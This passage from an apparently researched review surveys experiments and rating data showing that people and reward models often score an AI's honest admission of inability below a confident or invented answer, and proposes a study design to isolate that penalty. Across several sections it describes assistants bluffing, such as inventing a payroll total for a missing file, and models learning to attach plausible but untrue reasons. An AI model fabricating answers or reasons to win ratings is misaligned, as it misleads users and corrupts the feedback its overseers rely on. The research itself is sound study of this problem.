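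The rating question is also a problem because an admission contains no answer. Someone asked how satisfied they are with "the AI's answer" might choose 1 simply because the question is still unanswered, even if they think the assistant was right not to guess. When Nahar and colleagues asked afterwards whether people would rather get some answer from an AI system than none, the average was 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. The satisfaction scores suggest a much stronger preference for getting an answer. The instructions may have added to the dissatisfaction, because they described the study as a test of how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, and an admission gave participants nothing to judge.

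It is also unclear how often people were satisfied with answers they thought were wrong. Participants learned only at the end that some answers were deliberately false. Their average accuracy rating for these answers was 3.1, near the middle of the scale, so they probably believed many of them and doubted others. Nahar and colleagues argue that people can't have preferred false answers to admissions simply because they mistook them for correct ones, since they rated the false answers less accurate on average. But the average could still be near 3 if false answers scored well when people believed them and badly when they doubted them. In that case, people might have rated an answer they knew to be false no higher than an admission. To settle this, researchers would need to compare admissions only with the answers that each person judged to be wrong.

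Participants also had no use for the answers. They had not chosen the questions, and they received $2.94 whether or not they came to believe something false about seizures or viral infections. Someone who needed the answer for a sick child might care more about accuracy, but might also be more frustrated to get no answer.

### When people know that the answer is false

An earlier study avoids two of these problems. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) used questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to know about, so its admissions of not knowing were true. They also told participants in advance that one reply would acknowledge that ChatGPT might not know the answer, while the other would give false information.

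In the first experiment, 71 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each chose the reply they preferred from five pairs. They chose the false reply 247 out of 355 times, or about 70%. In the second, 80 people did the same, but after each choice they also had to say whether a sentence from the reply they chose was true or false. Anyone who got this wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. They chose the false reply 273 out of 400 times, or 68%. Those who chose it judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, so most of them seem to have understood what they had chosen.

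The check gave participants little extra reason to avoid the false reply, because they already knew it was false and choosing it did not make the check much harder to pass. In a related pair of experiments, the more honest version did make the check easier. People chose between an ordinary ChatGPT reply and the same reply with its false statements crossed out. About 60% preferred the ordinary version when they only had to choose, compared with 51% when they then had to judge a sentence.

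People's choices also conflicted with their stated opinions. Participants in the second experiment gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. Some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted it didn't know something. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this with people who believe in healthy eating but choose junk food. A simpler explanation is that participants had no use for the information, so they took "prefer" to mean which reply looked more like a proper answer.

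There are also reasons to doubt the exact percentages. In the second experiment, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with more education and 10% for those with less. It is hard to see why the preference would peak in the middle, and the two smaller groups made only 54 choices in total, from about eleven people. The statistical tests treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A breakdown by gender also reverses the two totals from the first experiment, presumably because of a labelling error, since the rest of the paper indicates that most people chose the falsehood.

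The study is still the most direct evidence that people sometimes pick an answer they know to be false over an honest admission. It fits the pattern that Nahar and colleagues found, although the people in both studies had little reason to care about the truth. ChatGPT chose differently when the researchers asked it to play people who matched the human participants in age, gender and education. It preferred the admission 71% of the time in the first experiment and 87% in the second. An AI judge may therefore reward admissions that human raters would mark down.

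### Opinions of a reply and opinions of the system

People can dislike an admission without thinking less of the assistant that made it. At the end of the session, participants in the 2026 experiment rated the AI system as a whole on thirteen items, including how likable, competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups gave similar ratings. The system that never admitted inability scored 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale than the average of the other four, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.28. A large overall penalty is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

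This may be because admissions made up at most four of the 18 replies. When the systems did answer, all five gave false answers half the time, which may have affected people's opinions more. Each participant also saw only one system, so nobody could compare a cautious assistant with one that always answered.

Participants also rated the cautious systems' answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that always replied, even though admitting inability might make a system seem more careful and its other answers more believable. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. Participants were right not to in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned the admissions without regard to what the models knew, and the cautious systems' other answers were wrong just as often. Finding out whether people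 come to value an assistant whose admissions do prevent errors would take experiments that tell participants which answers were right.

An earlier study, *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), also found no damage to people's opinion of the whole system. Participants sorted short phrases by whether they described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a simulated program. The program always labelled the 20 clear phrases correctly. For the ten ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", it gave one group the correct label, gave another the wrong label, and abstained for a third.

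The 108 participants included in the analysis gave the three programs almost the same ratings. On a seven-point scale of overall performance, the program that was always correct averaged 6.00, the one that abstained 5.89, and the one that gave wrong labels 5.75. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness did not differ detectably either. But on the ambiguous phrases, participants themselves chose the correct label 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and only 42% with wrong ones. More than half of the people who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

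This is weaker evidence that users tolerate abstention than it first appears. Participants had been told in the instructions that the program would sometimes reach no decision, so they expected it to abstain. They could also label the phrases themselves, so a missing suggestion was a minor inconvenience. If they did not mark down a program that misled them on a third of the phrases, their ratings may not have been sensitive enough to detect a penalty for abstaining. The study is better evidence that wrong suggestions do more harm than missing ones, and that users often do not notice the harm.

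Reward models usually learn from judgments of individual replies, and Nahar and colleagues found a large penalty in those judgments for replies that admit a limit. A developer could therefore find in a survey that users like an assistant that admits its limits, and still train the next version on ratings that discourage it from doing so.

Some people did hold admissions against the whole system. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, which is how much a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. They expected people with a greater need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with admissions, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and admissions was almost the same for people with a low need (1.96 points) and a high need (1.93).

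People with a high need for closure rated the system that never admitted inability 0.41 points higher overall than the others. People with a low need rated it lower, but that difference could have been chance. People with a high need were also somewhat worse at spotting false answers. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need.

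### Answers that come with doubt

An assistant that is unsure can also hedge, and people trust hedged answers less. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could look things up, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half of the time. For some of these participants, half of the engine's answers began with a personal expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

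People who saw hedges in the personal wording had less confidence in the engine's answers and agreed with them less often than people who saw no hedges. They also got more of the questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they followed fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The researchers attached hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges did not show which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check an unreliable source.

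The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. This resembles the experiment by Bhise and colleagues, in which parents trusted a doctor who said "not sure" less than one who only implied doubt. For an AI system, though, lower trust was useful, since the wording that lowered trust in the engine more also clearly helped its users.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment with trivia questions in which people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's".

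Users should rely less on an answer when the assistant honestly hedges it, so lower reliance is not in itself an admission penalty. It becomes a problem for training when raters also score the hedged reply lower. Kim and colleagues measured confidence and trust, which may not match the score people would give each reply. But the satisfaction scores in the 2026 experiment suggest a connection, because people tended to be more satisfied with a reply when they thought the AI was more confident in it, with a correlation of about 0.56 across all replies. Raters who reward a confident tone could push a model towards it even if they never see a plain admission.

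### What makes an admission easier to accept

There appears to be little direct evidence on how people react when an AI system lacks a skill or a tool. One reason may be that researchers have paid more attention to refusals on safety grounds. Von Recum and colleagues complained in 2024 that existing ways of classifying and testing refusals often covered what a model should not do but left out what it cannot do.

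Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment, reported in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. It included two studies of how people perceive different ways of denying a request, one about technical limitations and one about policy restrictions. Each compared a brief denial that gave no reason with three other styles, called factual, diverting and opinionated. People found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

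These studies compared denials only with one another, so they do not show how users would rate a better-worded admission compared with a made-up answer. Even when the admission in the 2026 experiment included a reason, it was close to the curt style because it did not suggest a next step. Some of the penalty that Nahar and colleagues found may therefore be due to brevity.

A larger experiment tested refusals on safety grounds. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people each judge eight replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The researchers gave each participant a harmless motive for half of the requests and a harmful one for the other half. Over the eight replies, every participant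 saw all five kinds:

- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- "partial compliance", a vague reply on the general topic
- a full answer.

People rated full answers best, partial compliance second, and direct refusals worst. Refusals that gave a reason or offered something else came between partial compliance and direct refusals. Those that gave a reason were rated slightly higher than those that offered something else, especially for transparency. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered people's positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

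However, partial compliance is a poor model for an honest assistant because Zheng and colleagues defined it as a reply in which the assistant seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and never says that it is declining. In the payroll example, the assistant would make some general remarks about how firms calculate payroll and not mention the missing spreadsheet. Users might rate this above "I can't read the total" and not learn that they forgot to attach the file. People may well like honest partial help too, but this experiment did not test it.

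The researchers also found that ratings depended far more on whether a reply matched what people expected than on the motive people had been given. If the same holds for inability, users may penalize an assistant less for admitting a limit they already know about. Someone who knows an assistant has no internet access will not be surprised that it can't look up this morning's share price.

The reward models used to train AI assistants do not always favor the replies users like. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of replies that users had rated. Of the four alternatives to a full answer, users liked partial compliance best, but the models often scored it lowest. Several models scored direct refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful. This makes sense for dangerous requests, which developers want a model to refuse even if users are displeased.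 User ratings from an experiment are therefore not enough to show what a particular reward model has learned.

Across these experiments, giving a reason helped somewhat. In the 2026 experiment, when admissions were rare, it closed about two-fifths of the gap in satisfaction between a bare admission and a false answer. Reasons had this effect even though the researchers had chosen them and they did not describe anything that had happened inside the models. A model trained on such ratings could learn to attach a plausible reason to every admission, whether or not the reason was true.

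A next step may help more than a reason, because it gives the user a way to get the task done. All of these experiments had people rate a reply before they could act on it. In the 2026 experiment, for example, participants could not rephrase the question or supply missing information. Real conversations continue, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which looks at refusals in mental health support, treats a refusal as an experience that develops over a whole conversation. The owner of the payroll spreadsheet might be annoyed to learn that no file arrived, then attach it and have the correct total within a minute, but a rating collected after the first reply would record only the annoyance.

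## What votes, ratings and chat logs show

In the experiments on AI replies, people mostly judged answers to questions they had not asked and did not need answered. Collections of votes, ratings and saved chats reflect more natural use, because most of the people in them wrote their own requests. These collections also resemble the data that developers train on. But nobody assembled them to study admissions of inability, so researchers have to identify the admissions afterwards, usually by searching for certain phrases or training a model to label the replies. Each study has counted something slightly different.

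### Words of doubt in training comparisons

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined four public datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and a smaller project's "synthetic" set. The researchers built a list of phrases that express doubt, drawn from the output of nine language models. They searched the datasets for these phrases and compared the texts raters had chosen with those they had rejected.

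Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. If every comparison has one winner and one loser, a text with such a phrase won about 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the phrase had no effect. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to both, so they were not rewarding emphatic confidence. But a plain statement already sounds confident, and people in the same paper's trivia experiment relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones.

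This is an early result about models from 2023 or before. It covers hedging rather than admissions of inability, since a summary that contains the word "perhaps" still does what the user asked. A count of phrases also doesn't measure whether the doubt was justified. Raters may have reasonably rejected some hedged texts because the hedge was unnecessary.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a newer analysis, comes closer to measuring justified doubt. Prolific, which recruits people for research, has participants in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then pick a winner. It used an AI judge to score the conversations on fourteen features and related the scores to 49,383 votes on 51 models, collected up to June 2026. When one reply was better calibrated than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 9% lower, which means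 about a 48% chance in an otherwise even contest.

The two penalties are similar in size but measure different things. Prolific's is more worrying for honest assistants because it applies to replies whose confidence, according to the AI judge, suited the facts. The judge could be wrong, particularly on topics where it makes the same mistakes as the models it scores.

### Admissions in Arena votes

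Votes on Arena offer better evidence on inability because Pasch (2025) separated it from policy refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* analyzes 49,938 votes from the site, then called Chatbot Arena, each cast after the visitor had sent a single message. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

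Pasch uses "technical refusal" for a reply that declines because the model lacks an ability or some information, as when someone asks for the price of gold and the model has no real-time data. A reply that declines but suggests an alternative still counts as a refusal, so the payroll reply that asks for the missing spreadsheet would be a technical refusal. A "technical disclaimer" mentions a limit but still attempts the task, so it is similar to a hedged answer. The ethical categories make the same distinction for replies that cite safety, law or morality.

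| Kind of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | not applicable |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Technical refusals won 16% of all their contests and 13% of those against a normal answer. Many of the rest were ties, some probably between two models that both declined. Excluding ties, technical refusals won about 26% of the votes and normal answers won 52%.

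Pasch then adjusted for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the topic of the request. A technical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, almost the same as the unadjusted gap of 20. This suggests that weak models and short replies do not explain most of the penalty. But the adjustment assumes that every extra character has the same effect, and going from one sentence to a full paragraph probably matters more than going from six paragraphs to seven.

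A technical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points, half as much as a technical refusal. Voters seem to have minded a stated limit less when some kind of answer followed it. Technical refusals closer to the topic of the request won slightly more often, by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Pasch detected no benefit from longer technical refusals, but the estimate was imprecise and consistent with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8.

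The votes do not record whether the normal answers were correct. Some admissions may have lost to answers that invented a gold price, and others to accurate accounts of an obscure battle that only one model could describe. The 13% figure averages over both situations, and nobody has counted how often each occurred.

### Ratings of several replies at once

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which people first said what they wanted from an AI and then rated replies from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 of these ratings, which 1,396 people gave to replies from 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different replies to the same request. They adjusted for the model, the order of the replies on the screen and other features of the text.

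Ratings were 2.14 points lower for each additional standard deviation of refusal or disclaimer language, and 5.56 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. They barely differed with "caution markers" (0.05 points).

Chen and colleagues did not test whether people mind doubt less than refusals. The caution markers they searched for are mostly safety advice, such as telling someone to seek professional help or be careful, and none of them expresses uncertainty about the model's answer.

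The refusal phrases also differ in meaning. Some state an inability ("I am unable to"), some may express a policy ("I will not"), and others only mention being an AI or having no personal opinions. This last group matters because about 61% of the conversations were about people's values or a controversial subject, and declining to take sides on abortion is different from being unable to do a task because a file is missing. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in the controversial conversations, perhaps because people expected some neutrality there.

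The search also misses many plain admissions. Its list doesn't include "I don't know", and it matches "I cannot" only before certain verbs, such as "provide" or "answer", so it also misses "I can't read". The payroll reply that asks for the missing spreadsheet would therefore count as having no refusal language.

The 2.14-point figure may understate the penalty for replies that the search does detect. Most replies probably contained none of the phrases, so a reply that did contain some could be well over one standard deviation above the rest. The figure also holds length constant, so a curt refusal would lose further points for being short.

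In later turns of the conversations, people rated two replies from the same model. Refusal language still went with lower ratings, by 0.81 points per standard deviation, and differences between models cannot explain that. Yet when the researchers searched the written comments, they found complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3% of participants, compared with 24% who asked for longer or more detailed replies. The search missed many indirect remarks, so the true shares are probably higher, but a developer who relied on written complaints might not notice the penalty in the ratings.

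### Whether people keep talking

Chat logs show what people did after a refusal, whether or not they rated it. But people who receive refusals have usually asked for different things from people who receive answers, so the two groups are hard to compare. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got around this by using the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one chat and carry out an identical one in another. In one log, ten chats with a version of GPT-4 began with the same request, for a television episode in which a cartoon character hypnotizes a cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

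Kireyev compared users who had sent very similar prompts to the same model and checked whether they sent another message after the first reply. Kireyev also adjusted statistically for the remaining differences in what they had asked and how risky it was. The logs covered 15 models, some of which appeared in two samples, making 19 cases. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no detectable effect.

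These results are weak evidence about how users react when an assistant lacks a file or tool. Kireyev used only prompts that an automated moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, so most refusals were presumably policy refusals, and the refusal label grouped these with safety and capability refusals. The size of the effect also depended on who was asking. The penalty for refusals by GPT-4o was 7.6 points among the risky prompts in ordinary traffic, but 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had built to contain as many risky prompts as possible.

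The study is more useful as a warning about simple comparisons. With the model Koala, users who received a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who received an answer. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points and could have been chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, which made refusals look like the cause in the simple comparison. Such comparisons could also make admissions of inability look worse than they are, if those admissions are most common on requests that people soon abandon anyway.

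Whether users keep chatting is also a poor measure of their satisfaction. In one sample of GPT-3.5 chats, refusals appeared to make users 8 percentage points more likely to continue, although the estimate was very uncertain. In that sample, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

This measure could be seriously misleading for admissions of inability. If the owner of the payroll spreadsheet learns that no file arrived and attaches it, the log records that the user stayed. If the owner believes an invented total and closes the window, the log records that the user left, as it would after a correct total. The honest reply would seem to do better than a correct answer, even if it annoyed the owner. Kireyev's measure also stops at the end of the conversation, so it cannot show whether people came back the next day.

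### Raters miss errors in confident answers

A vote for a wrong answer means something different if the voter thought the answer was right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well raters detect errors in answers written in different tones. They told five language models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. They also collected answers with no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

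| Tone of the answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which contained the fewest by the researchers' count, and missed about nine in ten of the errors in the authoritative ones. The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about sixty answers in each tone and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap between the columns is too wide to be explained by small errors in the researchers' labels.

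These figures leave out replies that refused to answer, but they help explain how raters could prefer a bluff to an admission. A rater is less likely to notice that a payroll total is invented if the reply sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that people gave higher quality ratings to answers that seemed more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. They point out that the effect could run in either direction, since a good answer may also seem more assertive.

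Another experiment in the same paper appears to show directly that people prefer a wrong answer to an admission that the assistant cannot answer. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusal lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered it far less.

But the models could do the tasks, such as summarizing an article included in the prompt. Under the instructions, a refusal was an error only if the request was reasonable, not if it was impossible. So the low scores went to unnecessary refusals and were justified. If the crowdworkers overlooked as many mistakes here as in the test of tone, factual errors would have little effect on the scores simply because few people noticed them.

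### Disagreement between raters

People recognize a refusal more easily than they agree on whether it was the better reply. In the experiment with ten kinds of error, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues sampled cases from two datasets in which raters disagreed about which of two responses was better, and sorted them by cause. Refusals over a model's capabilities played a part in 4% of the sampled disagreements in each dataset, compared with 38% and 44% for differences in length or level of detail. Raters disagreed on roughly a quarter to two-fifths of all pairs of responses, so disputes over capability would affect between 1% and 2% of all pairs.

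That estimate is based on a handful of examples. It also leaves out the capability refusals that raters agreed about, so it cannot show whether people disagree more about admissions than about other replies. Such disputes could be rare only because admissions are rare. Technical refusals were 3.2% of all replies in Pasch's data.

PRISM gives a better indication that people differ. Chen and colleagues found that some participants consistently penalized refusal language more than others did. Of the twelve text features they measured, only length had an effect that varied more from person to person. A developer could therefore record a larger or smaller penalty for the same replies depending on which raters it hired.

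### What else could explain the low ratings

Admissions differ from the replies they lose to in several ways besides honesty, including being shorter. In PRISM, length correlated with higher ratings more strongly than any other feature did, and people also perceived longer replies as more factual. In the 2026 votes, however, Prolific found that longer replies were slightly less likely to win. This may be because half the PRISM replies had 57 words or fewer, so extra words often added something useful, whereas current replies are usually long enough already. A one-line admission could still lose votes for being short today, because few other replies are that short.

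Admissions may also come more often from weaker models, which lose for other reasons. Comparisons that ignore this difference can be badly wrong. When Prolific measured flattery, the more flattering reply had 1.33 times the odds of winning, but only 1.12 times after an adjustment for each model's overall quality. But a similar adjustment hardly changed the penalty for technical refusals in the Arena data.

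Comparing two replies to the same request controls for difficulty, since a hard request lowers the ratings of every reply. But in the gold price and obscure battle examples, the comparison doesn't show whether the other model had a real answer.

Some of the admissions must also have been false and deserved to lose, but none of these studies checked what the models could do.

Studies that combine admissions with policy refusals will usually make the penalty for admissions look larger. If Pasch had combined technical and ethical refusals, the merged category would have won about 12% of its contests, against 16% for technical refusals alone. The distortion would be greater in data with a higher share of policy refusals.

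Labelling mistakes probably have the opposite effect. If software mislabels some ordinary answers as refusals and some refusals as ordinary answers, the two groups look more alike than they are.

The studies deal with these problems to different degrees.

| Study | Allows for length | Allows for the model | Separates inability from policy | Checks whether the other reply was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
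| *Relying on the Unreliable* | No | No | Counts doubt, not refusals | No |
| Pasch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kireyev | Only in a side analysis | Yes | No | No |

In Kireyev's side analysis, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals by one version of GPT-4 and 9.6 points for longer ones. This fits the idea that people dislike curtness in particular, although the longer refusals may also have been responses to different requests.

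The last column is the most relevant to bluffing. Pasch's study gives good evidence that AI assistants lose votes when they admit they cannot do something, and that response length and weak models do not fully explain the loss. It cannot show how many of those votes went to invented answers.

### A comparison that would isolate the penalty

To measure the penalty for an honest admission, researchers would need to compare it with a wrong answer to the same request. They could start with tasks the assistant cannot do, such as adding up a spreadsheet that nobody attached, so that every admission is true. They would keep the spreadsheet themselves to check that an invented total didn't match the real one by luck.

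One model would write both replies, to rule out differences between models. The researchers would edit the replies to the same length and layout and show them in random order to people who did not know which was which. After choosing, each person would say whether they thought the total was correct. This would separate people who were fooled by the total from people who doubted it but still preferred the reply.

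Matching the replies for length creates another problem. A model can easily fill sixty words with an invented payroll breakdown, but a sixty-word admission needs extra content, such as a reason or a next step, which can itself raise ratings. The best solution is probably to test a short and a long version of each reply. Researchers could then see how much the extra content helps, and whether a short admission still gets lower ratings than an equally short bluff.

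Showing other people the same admission next to the correct total would also help. Suppose 90% of them preferred the correct total to the admission, and 85% of the raters shown the wrong total preferred that. Most of the admission's low rating would then come from leaving the task undone, and raters would be giving the correct answer hardly more credit than the invented one. If the figures were 90% and 40%, the ratings would be favoring the correct total over the admission, and the admission over the wrong total, as they should. Researchers could also compare the admission with a policy refusal of the same length, to test whether people mind "I can't" less than "I won't" when everything else is equal.

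Neither of the closest experiments did all of this. Nahar and colleagues used false admissions, and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues told people beforehand that the other reply was false.

The study would normally need only a few dozen votes from different people to detect a penalty as large as the one for technical refusals on Arena, which won 26% of decided votes. It would need more than 2,000 votes to detect a penalty as small as the one for words of doubt, where the hedged text won about 47% of the time.

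Companies with large chat logs could try something similar without running an experiment. Kireyev notes that the method works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance, including hedging. If a model sometimes admits that a file is missing and sometimes invents its contents, a company could compare the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the two kinds of reply. Using ratings would avoid treating every further message as a sign of satisfaction.

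However, the method needs a model that does both fairly often. Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for one version of Llama 2 because it refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answers to compare. Bluffing is also hard to study in recent models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, rarely invented missing context even on test prompts, so a company might have to search a very large log to find enough bluffs.

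## Whether the penalty lasts once people learn who was right

People gave almost all the votes and ratings described so far before anyone knew whether the answers were correct. Suppose the owner of the payroll spreadsheet gives a thumbs-up to the invented total of $48,210, and a week later the accountant reports that the firm actually paid $61,300. The owner would now rather have been told that the file was missing, but the developer's data still contain the thumbs-up.

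If people penalize assistants for admitting limits mainly because they mistake bluffs for knowledge, the penalty should shrink or reverse once they learn who was right, but it should last if they mainly dislike being left without an answer. Psychologists have tested a similar question with human advisers by varying how confident an adviser sounds and how often the adviser is right.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

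Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues ran two early experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. Readers found the sure witness more credible, but when the transcript also showed the witness making a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room, they found the uncertain witness more credible. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but switched to the other after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

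The original paper, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), reports that a mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about that particular statement. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they get evidence of how well calibrated the speaker is. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults used such evidence, but five- and six-year-olds noticed confidence and errors only separately.

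Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied whether people could find out who was right. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. After a first guess, each person received an estimate from a fictional adviser and could revise the guess. The adviser was either right all five times or wrong all five times, and claimed to be either about 95% sure or about 30% sure. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. This group rated the adviser's credibility out of 5 as follows:

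| Adviser | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure | 4.41 | 2.39 |
| About 30% sure | 4.27 | 2.98 |

People who never learned who was right rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the estimates were correct. Among people who did learn, the gap between confident and unsure advisers who had been right could be chance (4.41 against 4.27). For advisers who had been wrong, the ranking reversed, and the unsure ones scored higher.

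The ratings also suggest that always sounding sure earns a better rating than always sounding unsure for advisers who are right more than about 81% of the time. This assumes that an adviser's rating rises in a straight line with the share of answers they get right. The same calculation gives about 65% for an earlier experiment in the paper, with 184 people. Both figures are rough because no adviser in either experiment had a mixed record. But an assistant that is usually right could sound certain every time and still end up with a better reputation than one that always sounded unsure. An assistant that expressed doubt only where it was likely to be wrong would do better than both, provided that users found out which answers were right.

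A third group could buy that information for one lottery ticket, while a good guess earned at most two. They bought it only 22% of the time. Among people with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. People may therefore be less likely to check whether an adviser is right when the adviser bluffs.

Advisers do not always lose clients when their errors become known, either. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had advisers sell their advice. The advisers' overconfidence helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they competed with other sellers than when each had a single customer. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that buyers could see in advance how confident each adviser was. In later rounds, buyers tended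 to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than cancelled this out. A rater who compares two replies side by side is in much the same position as those buyers.

### Which kinds of doubt people dislike

The unsure advisers in these experiments still gave an answer, so they are more like an assistant that hedges than one that says "I can't read the total". How an adviser expresses doubt also matters. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports eleven experiments in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or said that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice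 was uncertain.

People disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably", an exception noted in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a range around a numerical forecast usually made people somewhat more likely to follow it.

People seem to dislike an adviser who sounds unsure of themselves more than they dislike advice that says the outcome is uncertain. An assistant that lacks a spreadsheet has no basis for an honest range for the total, but it can still state confidently what it does know, such as "No spreadsheet came with your message." These experiments did not test whether such firm wording would reduce the penalty for admitting a limitation.

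Forecasts may also be an easy case, since everyone knows that nobody can be certain who will win a match. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) measured how reflective people were with a short test of puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people thought moderately confident advisers were more expert. This difference disappeared when the situation suggested that an expert could be certain. An expert can be certain of a payroll total, so even reflective users may expect a definite figure.

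Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. An assistant's confidence would vary in this way if it answered most questions firmly and admitted its limits on the rest. But Nahar and colleagues found no such benefit in people's overall opinions of AI systems that sometimes declined to answer.

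### AI assistants with feedback after every answer

In the second part of the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people could learn from experience. They played 50 rounds with an AI agent called Marvin, which named the capitals of little-known countries. In each round, players could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later, for no points. They then received feedback. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players could come out ahead only by noticing how sure Marvin sounded.

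For one group of 25 people, Marvin was calibrated throughout. In the early rounds these players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the doubtful ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and 1%. Over the whole game they made the right choice 97% of the time.

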